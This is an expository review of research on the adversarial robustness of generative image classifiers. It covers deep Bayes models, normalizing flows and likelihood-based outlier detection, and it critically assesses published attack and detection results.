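Li and colleagues attacked all seven models on MNIST and on a two-class task, distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. For comparison, they added a Bayesian neural network (BNN), implemented as an ordinary network that randomly switches off 30% of its units each time it runs. On unaltered aeroplanes and frogs, the generative models were 89% to 92% accurate and the others 95% to 97%. The attacks used only the 1,577 of 2,000 test images that every model had classified correctly, so the attack results for this task leave out the generative models' extra errors.

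The table shows accuracy under two attacks. The second, the momentum iterative method (MIM), is a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

| Classifier | MNIST, 0.2, PGD | MNIST, 0.3, PGD | MNIST, 0.3, MIM | Aeroplane/frog, 0.05, PGD | Aeroplane/frog, 0.05, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 37.7% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GFY | 27.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
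| GBZ | 57.4% | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| GBY | 35.9% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| DFX | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DFZ | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DBX | 18.3% | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| BNN | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

On the photographs, the generative models do far better than the discriminative ones at a perturbation limit of 0.05, which is larger than the usual 8/255 (about 0.03). If we count the images that Li and colleagues left out, GBZ's 83.9% corresponds to between 66% and 77% of the full test set, still well above anything the discriminative models could reach.

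The MNIST results are much weaker. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the generative models keep 6% to 33% accuracy under PGD, or 2% to 30% on a separate sample of 1,000 digits, where the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues kept 88%. GBZ, the best of them under PGD, falls from 32.5% to 5.6% under MIM. Since an attacker would use whichever attack works better, the lower figure for each model is the relevant one: 1.5% to 7.7% for the generative classifiers and 6.0% for DBX, a discriminative one. At 0.2, the generative classifiers keep 23% to 38% and DBX keeps 18%. The generative models therefore have a modest advantage over DBX at moderate perturbations and none at 0.3, although DFX and DFZ do far worse than either.

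Li and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change that causes an error. A constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing the error. With c = 10, the generative models kept 77% to 89% accuracy on images of aeroplanes and frogs, while the others kept 26% to 39%. On MNIST, many of the images that fooled generative models looked ambiguous, such as a 4 that had almost become a 9. But GBZ still classified 67% of digits correctly at the largest c, even though the attack doesn't limit the size of the change, and GFZ's accuracy rose from 21% to 28% as c went from 100 to 1,000. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, these two results point to a problem with the attack.

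### The latent bottleneck

DBX differs from DFX in that its label depends on the image only through z, and on MNIST this makes it much more robust. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues varied the number of latent dimensions in the three bottleneck models. Under PGD at 0.2, DBX's accuracy was 37% with 16 dimensions, 27% with 32, 18% with 64 and 3% with 128, while its accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%. GBY fell less, from 50% to 35%, and GBZ showed no clear trend. A plausible explanation is that a z with few dimensions cannot encode the faint details that an attacker exploits.

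Gradient masking is another explanation, and probably the better one for DBX. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat chance accuracy, about 10% on MNIST. Yet DBX with 16 dimensions kept 52% accuracy at this limit under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Li and colleagues considered masking unlikely because MIM broke DBX completely at 0.9. This is weak evidence against masking, since any adequate attack should already reduce accuracy to chance at 0.5.

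In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-examined discriminative models that share DBX's structure but are trained with an added penalty on the information that z keeps about x. They found the same impossible accuracy under FGSM at 0.5. When they ran PGD at 0.2 on MNIST from more and more random starting points, accuracy fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, their most robust bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy at 8/255 under a strong set of attacks, and results varied greatly between training runs. They conclude that poor gradients had probably inflated earlier results. They did not test generative bottleneck models, which Li and colleagues had attacked with the same 40-step PGD. Nothing in Li and colleagues' paper suggests that they tried many restarts.

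### What the gradient-masking checks can show

Li and colleagues checked the generative models for gradient masking by running three attacks that do not need the classifier's gradients. Two of these transfer perturbed images from a substitute network that imitates the classifier. The first substitute learns from the class probabilities the classifier gives to the training images. The second learns only from the labels the classifier returns for up to 64,000 images submitted by the attacker. The third attack, SPSA, comes from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) and estimates the gradient numerically from the classifier's scores.

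All three attacks were less effective than white-box PGD. On MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.3, the generative models kept 49% to 69% accuracy on the transferred PGD images and 56% to 79% under SPSA. On aeroplanes and frogs, at a perturbation size of 0.05, they kept at least 95% accuracy under SPSA. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness.

This conclusion is too strong, because the checks can give evidence of masking but cannot rule it out. PGD's better results show only that the gradients were more useful than the substitutes tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that completely ineffective defences can pass every such test on their own checklist.

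Both kinds of black-box attack were also badly suited to deep Bayes. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer works well only when the substitute closely resembles the target, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they provide weak evidence about a classifier whose claimed accuracy is below about 50%. The substitutes here were ordinary discriminative networks, which Li and colleagues' own experiments show are poor stand-ins for a generative model. On MNIST at 0.3, perturbations that had fooled DFX or DFZ left the generative models 61% to 68% accurate, while those that had fooled GFZ or GBY left the other generative models only 18% to 30% accurate.

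SPSA compares the classifier's scores on nearly identical images, but a deep Bayes classifier draws new latent vectors each time it scores an image, and the resulting noise can hide the small difference between the scores. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common type on which gradient-free attacks fail.

The random draws also make the exact gradient noisy. In an appendix experiment, Li and colleagues changed PGD to account for the random latent vectors, and accuracy on MNIST at 0.2 fell from 57% to 36% for GBZ and from 36% to 22% for GBY. The main white-box results had therefore overstated robustness, even though the models passed the masking checks.

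A more demanding check is to plant an error and test whether the attack can find it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all of a network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies at the edge of the allowed distance. The copies at the edge are adversarial by construction. If an attack cannot find one, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. But the researchers note that the test may be hard or impossible to build for classifiers that compare likelihoods, because these have no separate last layer to replace.

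### Three detection rules

Since a deep Bayes classifier computes p(x, y) for every class, it can also reject suspicious images at almost no extra cost. Li and colleagues tested three rules:

- Marginal detection rejects an image if p(x), the sum of p(x, y) over all classes, is unusually low.
- Logit detection rejects an image if p(x, y) is unusually low for the predicted class. This can catch an image that is plausible overall but not as a member of that class.
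- Divergence detection compares the output probabilities with the average output for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the KL divergence between them is large. It needs no density, so it also works for discriminative classifiers.

Li and colleagues set each threshold so that the rule rejected 5% of unaltered training images. On MNIST under PGD at 0.3, marginal detection caught 84% to 98% of the successful attacks on generative models, logit detection 92% to 99%, and divergence detection about 91%. On aeroplanes and frogs at 0.05, marginal and logit detection caught only 6% to 17%, not far above their false-alarm rate, and divergence detection caught 33% to 40%. They attribute the poor results to the decoder's squared pixel error, which suits photographs poorly, but later density models that avoid it have also failed to detect unusual natural images.

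These attackers did not know that there was a detector. Li and colleagues therefore built one more attack, which adds a penalty whenever the detection score exceeds its threshold. A weight λ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and escaping detection. For GBZ on MNIST at 0.2, with logit detection, the results were:

| λ | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images that fool both |
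|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

The last column follows from the other two. Li and colleagues stress the trade-off and conclude that the attack cannot break both the classifier and the detector at once. That is a fair description of this attack on digits, but 22% of images still get past both, which is a substantial failure rate, and an attacker could try several values of λ on each image.

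The claim does not hold on aeroplanes and frogs. At 0.1, the same attack left GBY with 29% accuracy, and logit detection caught only 2% of the successful attacks, so about 70% of images fooled both the classifier and the detector. Accuracy was almost the same as when the attack ignored the detector, so the trade-off had disappeared. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack found a "hole" in the model's density, like those Chen and colleagues later found in ABS.

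### The CIFAR-10 version

GFZ and GFY stayed below 50% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and even PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model, reached only 72%. To get a usable classifier, Li and colleagues trained GBZ, GBY and DBX on features instead of pixels. The features came from an inner layer of VGG16, a discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generative models describe how these features are distributed within each class. Distances between such features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The combined models classified 88% to 93% of unaltered images correctly.

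They were also more robust than VGG16, which kept 0.6% accuracy under PGD at 0.02. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, GBZ kept 38%, GBY 27% and DBX 3%. With features from a later layer, GBZ and GBY kept only 6% and 9%, while DBX hardly changed. The generative part therefore seems to help more when it models less-processed features. At 0.05, GBZ with the earlier features kept 24%, and marginal detection caught 97% of the successful attacks.

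However, this is a generative classifier of features, and a discriminative network still computes those features from the image. Li and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might find a small change to an image that moves its features close to those of another class.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues carried out this attack in 2020, when they circumvented Deep Bayes and twelve other defences. They chose GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found most robust, and attacked the MNIST model at 0.3 and the VGG16-based CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, with the divergence detector in place for both.

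More PGD steps and more latent samples did not help the attack at first, but trying a few thousand random perturbations brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. This worked because the classifier's output varied so much between runs. It misclassified the same unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until an error occurred. Drawing more latent vectors would fix this but make classification slower.

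Tramèr and colleagues then took the class score apart. For GBZ, the logarithm of each term in s_c is a sum of four parts:

log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y)

The first part measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, and the second how well z predicts the candidate label. Only the second mattered, because the others hardly differed between classes. The attack therefore applied PGD to this part alone, averaging over 100 latent vectors to reduce noise. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets, and the detector caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% of those on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

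To fool the detector as well, they first tried to minimise the KL divergence directly, which was slow and did not work. For CIFAR-10 they found a much simpler method. They picked an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a small perturbation that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

where Φ(x) stands for the VGG16 features of x. Once the features match, everything the classifier and detector compute from them matches too. This attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, their perturbed images fooled both parts with a probability of about 90%, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classifier's randomness caused the remaining failures. When they fixed the random draws, which did not change the accuracy on unaltered digits, the attack succeeded every time.

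For the MNIST classifier alone, this was a smaller drop than it seems, since Li and colleagues' own MIM attack had already reduced GBZ's accuracy to 5.6%. Detection changed more, because it had caught more than 90% of those MIM attacks. On CIFAR-10, the later attack refuted both the accuracy and the detection claims. But that result is weak evidence about generative models of images, because the attack worked by manipulating the features of a discriminative network.

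The finding about the four parts does more to weaken the case for generative classifiers. In GBZ, the image decoder p(x|z) does not receive the label, so it can favour one class over another only through the choice of z. The decision came almost entirely from p(y|z), a network that predicts the label from the latent vector, as in DBX. GBZ, the structure that looked most robust, therefore hardly used the density of the image to choose between classes.

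GFY and GBY have no p(y|z) term, so the same shortcut cannot be used against them, and Tramèr and colleagues did not attack them. They also did not test the aeroplane and frog task, where the generative models had shown their largest advantage. Those results come from attacks that underestimated GBZ's errors elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues also left open whether their methods would work against ABS.

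## Normalizing flows: robust on digits, broken on CIFAR-10

ABS and the deep Bayes classifiers could only approximate the likelihood, in ways that made attack results hard to interpret. A normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly in a single pass. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) built generative classifiers from flows and tested them on MNIST and on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They also proved that an accurate density model does not guarantee robustness.

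### How a flow classifies an image

A normalizing flow is a neural network f that also runs backwards. It turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) with as many entries as the image has values, and different images always give different vectors. Training shapes f so that the vectors of real images follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

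The first term is the Gaussian's log-density at z. The second corrects for how much f stretches the space around x, which the determinant measures. For example, if x is a single number and f doubles it, the inputs lie twice as close together as the outputs, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

Most networks have no inverse, and the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix takes a lot of computation. Coupling layers solve both problems. Each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with s(a)·b + t(a), where an ordinary neural network computes the scales s and the shifts t. Because a is unchanged, one can recompute s(a) and t(a) and undo the step. The log-determinant is the sum of log |s| over the entries of b. Fetaya and colleagues stacked dozens of these layers in a version of Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018.

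The flow classifier gives each class its own Gaussian, p(z|y) = N(μ_y, Σ_y). The Jacobian determinant is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared, so the classifier picks the class whose Gaussian has the highest density at z. One pass through the network is enough for all ten classes. The determinant still affects p(x), which the detector uses to reject improbable images.

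### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

Gilmer and colleagues used their two spheres to show that adversarial inputs can lie on the data manifold. Fetaya and colleagues did not think this settled the matter for generative classifiers. An attack might lower the likelihood of the correct class without raising that of the other class, and a detector would then flag the input. The spheres also do not overlap, so a model that confuses them assigns probability where a class has no data. This makes the KL divergence between model and data infinite in one direction, so the model is poor by that measure. They therefore constructed an example in which the divergence is small in both directions.

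The example has two equally common classes in d dimensions. In class 0, a small share λ₁ of the inputs evenly fills a ball of radius 1, and the rest fill a thin shell between radii 1 and 1 + Δ. In class 1, an even smaller share λ₂ fills the same ball, and the rest fill a distant shell between radii 2 and 3. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

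If d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001, a ball of radius 1.1 has 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The model's version of class 0 therefore gives the inner ball a share of only 4 × 10⁻⁴², compared with a true share of 0.001. This error is very large but affects only one in a thousand inputs of the class. The KL divergence is about 0.044 nats from data to model and about 0.0005 nats from model to data (a nat is 1.44 bits).

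For a point in the inner ball, Bayes' rule gives

truth: p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) ≈ 0.999

model: q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)ᵈ) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁶

In the inner ball, the correct answer is almost always class 0, but the model gives class 1 a probability of nearly 1. This causes errors on only 0.05% of ordinary inputs. But 49.95% of all inputs lie in the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly, and each is at most 0.1 away from the inner ball. An attacker can cause a confident error by moving one of these inputs straight inwards. A detector that rejects low-density inputs accepts the altered input, because the model assigns it a density about 2.5 × 10³⁵ times that of the original.

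The example rules out any general theorem that a small KL divergence makes a generative classifier robust or makes its errors detectable. It does not show that flows trained on images fail this way, since Fetaya and colleagues chose both the data and the model by hand. They note that the weakness comes from the geometry of the data and not from any learning method. An exact model would not make these errors. The example also does not affect guarantees for a particular classifier, such as the radius that Schott and colleagues computed for ABS.

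With these numbers, a detector that rejects suspiciously high densities as well as low ones would catch the "undetectable" attack. However, a smaller λ₂ of about 4 × 10⁻³⁹ would still leave the model 99.9% confident in the wrong class while raising the density only a thousandfold, far less than the densities of ordinary images vary.

### What the label is worth

The practical trouble starts with the training objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of

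−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to describe its label given the image. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the label. At 3.53 bits for each of its 3,072 values, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,800 bits. Perfect classification would therefore reduce the total by 0.03%, and a slightly better model of fur or sky would save more bits. But a confident wrong prediction can add any number of bits, so the objective favours spreading probability across the classes.

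Fetaya and colleagues tried three training methods. The first used likelihood alone. The second, reweighting, divided only the image term by the number of values in the image, which multiplied the label's relative weight by 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The third, the split prior, reserved a few entries of z for the label and trained them like the outputs of an ordinary classifier.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per value |
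|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

They padded each image with channels of random noise, so the bit counts are not exactly comparable with those of other flows. Raising CIFAR-10 accuracy by 27 percentage points added about 200 bits to the description of each image, although the label itself carries only 3.3 bits of information. The two better classifiers also rely on a discriminative term for their accuracy, so their training is not purely generative. The conflict between likelihood and accuracy was even clearer in PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from those before it. Trained on likelihood alone, it needed 3.05 bits per value but classified only 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a heavily weighted label term, its accuracy rose to 85.8%, but it needed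 3.34 bits per value.

Newer models have the same problem. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied TARFlow, a transformer-based flow that generates images of nearly the quality of diffusion models. Using a gradient shortcut instead of comparing 1,000 likelihoods, the paper estimated TARFlow's accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at only 40%. Training the flow's internal features to match those of a pretrained vision network raised accuracy to 57%. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) applied the label argument to an autoregressive image model, fine-tuning it to raise the likelihood of each image under the correct label and lower it under a wrong one. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 83.3% to 88.7%, but accuracy on sketches fell from 36.0% to 34.8%. In all these cases, the improvement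 came from an extra training signal and not from a better fit to the pixels.

The label's small contribution to the likelihood also weakens logit detection, which rejects an image with an unusually low density under its predicted class. To be 99.999% sure of one class out of ten, a classifier needs a lead of about ln 10 + ln(0.99999/0.00001) = 13.8 nats over the other classes. (Fetaya and colleagues write "about 6", using base-10 logarithms.) But an image's log-likelihood is in the thousands and varies between images by much more than 13.8. When the researchers compared each test image's likelihood under the correct class with its likelihood under the best wrong class, the gap was too small to stand out from this variation. The detector therefore does not treat a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" as an outlier, even when the classifier is certain that it shows a cat.

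### Attacks on the classifier and the detector

Fetaya and colleagues attacked the reweighted and split-prior models with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients, and the Boundary Attack, which does not. They counted only perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, or about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is very strict, less than a tenth of the L2 change possible at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. The detector rejected any image that needed more than 1.4 bits per value to encode on MNIST, or 4 on CIFAR-10. It accepted every real MNIST test digit but only 78.6% of real CIFAR-10 test images.

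Each attack came in two versions, one that ignored the detector and one designed to evade it. To evade it, the Carlini–Wagner attack added a penalty for exceeding the threshold. The Boundary Attack treated rejected images as an eleventh class, "non-image". Because the detector always rejects random noise, this attack started from a real image of another class and moved towards the original. The table shows how often an attack fooled both the classifier and the detector, with the reweighted model first and the split prior second.

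| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack, ignoring the detector | 43% / 36% | 67% / 72% |
| Carlini–Wagner, evading the detector | 17% / 14% | 6% / 3% |
| Boundary Attack, evading the detector | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack succeeded on every image, even though the detector rejected a fifth of real images. The Carlini–Wagner results alone would have suggested a strong defence. Li and colleagues had relied on that attack, among others, in their tests on images of aeroplanes and frogs, and Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li's group had not tried the Boundary Attack.

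Calling these flows robust on MNIST is too generous, despite the 0% in the last row. The simpler Boundary Attack, which ignored the detector, still got past it on 43% and 36% of digits, so the 0% reflects a poor attack and is little evidence of robustness. Without the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both classifiers on every digit, at the same distance limit where ABS had kept 80% accuracy. A stricter detection threshold might have stopped more attacks, since this one rejected no real digits.

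### Blending two images

The Boundary Attack has to move from one real image towards another while the detector keeps accepting it. To find out whether such a path exists, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes,

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀

for 100 values of α between 0 and 1. They used 1,487 pairs from MNIST and 1,179 from CIFAR-10. In every pair, the model classified both original images correctly and the detector accepted them.

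When one digit was gradually blended into another, the likelihood and the classifier's confidence both fell partway. Only 0.5% of digit pairs passed as real throughout the blend, compared with 100% of CIFAR-10 pairs. The blended photographs were on average slightly more likely under the model than real ones, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one to the other. The CIFAR-10 model therefore lacks the separate high-density regions for each class that the off-manifold conjecture requires, and an attacker can turn a cat into a lorry without triggering the detector.

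Zimmermann and colleagues later built a likelihood model for CIFAR-10 that does pass the same test, a score-based classifier related to diffusion models.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

Fetaya and colleagues explain the contrast by class-unrelated entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the variation among images of the same class. This entropy is small for digits and large for photographs.

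They tested the explanation by replacing the black background of each MNIST digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph in greyscale. The digit remained as recognisable as before, but the density of the whole image became hard to model. They then blurred the photographs in controlled steps to make the background easier to model.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
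| Digits, strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits, slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits, sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the classifier was almost as accurate as on plain MNIST, but it again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real images. This is good evidence that low accuracy did not cause the failure on CIFAR-10, since the experiment kept the classification task fixed and changed only the background. The same conclusion is plausible for adversarial robustness but unproven, because the experiment tested blended images and not attacks.

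The result also counts against the argument that a generative classifier is harder to fool because it has to model every pixel. Here, modelling every pixel hides the errors, because the background accounts for most of the likelihood and a detector that uses the total cannot pick out a few odd bits in the digit.

### High likelihood for foreign images

Fetaya and colleagues had some warning that likelihood might be a poor detector. A few months earlier, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers only 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, so the model gave a much higher density to images unlike anything in its training data. A Glow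 model trained on pictures of clothing did the same with MNIST digits. VAEs and PixelCNNs had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to variance. The pixels of both datasets have similar averages, but those of SVHN vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a flow whose determinant is the same for every image, they approximated the log-density near the shared average by its curvature. The expected advantage of SVHN is then proportional to

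12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²

where the numbers are the differences in variance in the three colour channels and the α's depend on the network's weights. The sum cannot be negative, whatever the weights. The approximation is crude, but its prediction held when they moved the pixels of real images closer to grey, which raised the likelihood. It probably explains the blending test as well, because averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of each pixel.

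An input can have a high density and still be improbable. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample, but practically every sample lies about 55 units from the centre because the region near it has so little volume. Nalisnick's follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This helps with house numbers but not with out-of-distribution images that have ordinary likelihoods, and the same paper reports that the test's success on a given pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test and concludes that failures of the simple likelihood rule do not prove that the models are wrong.

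### What causes the failure

Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the likelihood objective was to blame. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure mostly to the architecture. A coupling layer gets a high likelihood when it can predict half of the pixels from the other half, and the easiest way to do this is to copy the colour of neighbouring pixels. Copying works as well on digits as on the clothing images the flow was trained on. Restricting the networks inside the coupling layers improved detection, as did training the flow on high-level features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that a flow can give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one if it is explicitly trained to do so.

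The two explanations are more compatible than this disagreement suggests. Many densities achieve almost the same likelihood on the training data, and the objective barely distinguishes those that capture the content of the images from those that do not. The architecture then determines which density training produces.

A perfect density model would not fully solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it can turn a low-density point into a high-density one and so change whether the detector flags it. This does not affect classification, because the change multiplies the density of every class by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

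Later detectors use more than the density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple foreign images lie in regions where the density is high but the volume, and so the total probability, is negligible. The inner ball in the counterexample is such a region. The researchers estimate the volume from the number of directions in which the model lets an image vary, and reject an image if either this number or the likelihood is low. The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the method raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936, but it reached only 0.655 on celebrity photographs. A diffusion model's likelihood did just as badly on house numbers as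 the flow's, at 0.064, so the problem is not specific to flows.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an exact identity. If P is the training distribution, Q the foreign one and q the model, then

E_P[log q] − E_Q[log q] = KL(Q‖q) − KL(P‖q) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy. Even when q fits P perfectly, foreign data get the higher average likelihood if their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖q). Kim and Yoon therefore add noise to each test image before the flow scores it, and add more the less the image resembles the training data according to a pretrained vision network. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this raises AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992.

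But the flow contributes little here. The similarity measure alone scores 0.995, and when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, it still scored 0.994. In their comparison, the typicality test, which does use the flow's own likelihood, scored at most 0.93 on house numbers and at most 0.38 on celebrities, which is worse than chance. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) likewise finds that typicality and a related test keep biases from the likelihood itself. Cao, Lu and colleagues also found the problem in flows for speech synthesis, in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

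All these comparisons use unaltered out-of-distribution data, but an attacker can also alter inputs to manipulate the likelihood score directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) demonstrates such attacks on Glow and on RealNVP, an earlier flow. A hybrid form of adversarial training made the scores more robust while keeping them high on unaltered test images.

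## Stronger likelihood models: a flow on ImageNet and a score-based model on CIFAR-10

The flows that Fetaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 failed under attack. Two later classifiers test whether a better density model is harder to fool. One is a flow for ImageNet, and the other is a score-based model, closely related to image-generating diffusion models, that combines high likelihood with high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

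### Balancing the image against the label

The ImageNet flow uses a training objective from Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning a representation z that keeps as much as possible about the label y and as little as possible about the image x. It minimises

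I(x, z) − β̂ · I(y, z)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β̂ sets the balance. A flow is invertible, so z reveals x completely and I(x, z) is infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues make it finite by adding Gaussian noise to each image, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one brightness level. They prove that, for small noise and up to a constant, minimising the first term amounts to maximising the likelihood of the noisy images without their labels. The second term becomes the log-probability of the correct label. For an image with D values, the loss is then

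loss = −log q(x) / D − β · log q(y|x)

where β is the balance after rescaling by D. As in the earlier flow, each class has its own Gaussian in the space of z, and q(x) sums over the classes. Despite the name, the network still keeps nearly everything about the image, so the loss gives no reason to expect it to filter out the faint details that attackers exploit.

Ordinary maximum likelihood corresponds to β = 1/D, about 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, and β = 1 matches the reweighting that Fetaya and colleagues tried. Ardizzone and colleagues explain that ordinary maximum likelihood classifies badly because it pulls z towards the centre of the correct class without pushing it away from the other centres, so the centres drift together. The label term adds this push. On CIFAR-10, ordinary maximum likelihood gave 38% accuracy at 4.81 bits per value, and β = 1 gave 90% at 5.25 bits. A comparable non-invertible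 network reached 93%. Most of that gap comes from invertibility, since the same invertible network reached only 91% when trained purely to classify.

They also generated images from the Gaussians of individual classes. For frogs, the flow produced only texture, so they infer that it classifies frogs by texture alone. Modelling every pixel was supposed to prevent this kind of shortcut.

### Accuracy and corrupted images on ImageNet

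In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2020) scaled this method up to ImageNet. They modelled their flow on ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, with the same number of blocks at each resolution, but the flow has three times as many parameters and needs about twice as much computation. They trained seven versions with β ranging from 1 to infinity. At infinity, only the label term counts.

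The classifiers were tested under distribution shift on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, each at five strengths. The corruption error in the table is relative to AlexNet, an early network that scores 100, and lower is better. The last column gives the AUROC of a typicality test for telling corrupted images from ordinary ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Bits per value | Corruption error | Corruption detection (AUROC) |
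|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 98.5 | 0.76 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 88.2 | 0.71 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 86.8 | 0.66 |
| Flow, β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 83.1 | 0.56 |
| Flow, β = ∞ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 83.4 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 78.2 | – |

(For β = 1, Mackowiak and colleagues give an average detection score of 0.68, but their scores for the 15 corruptions average 0.76.)

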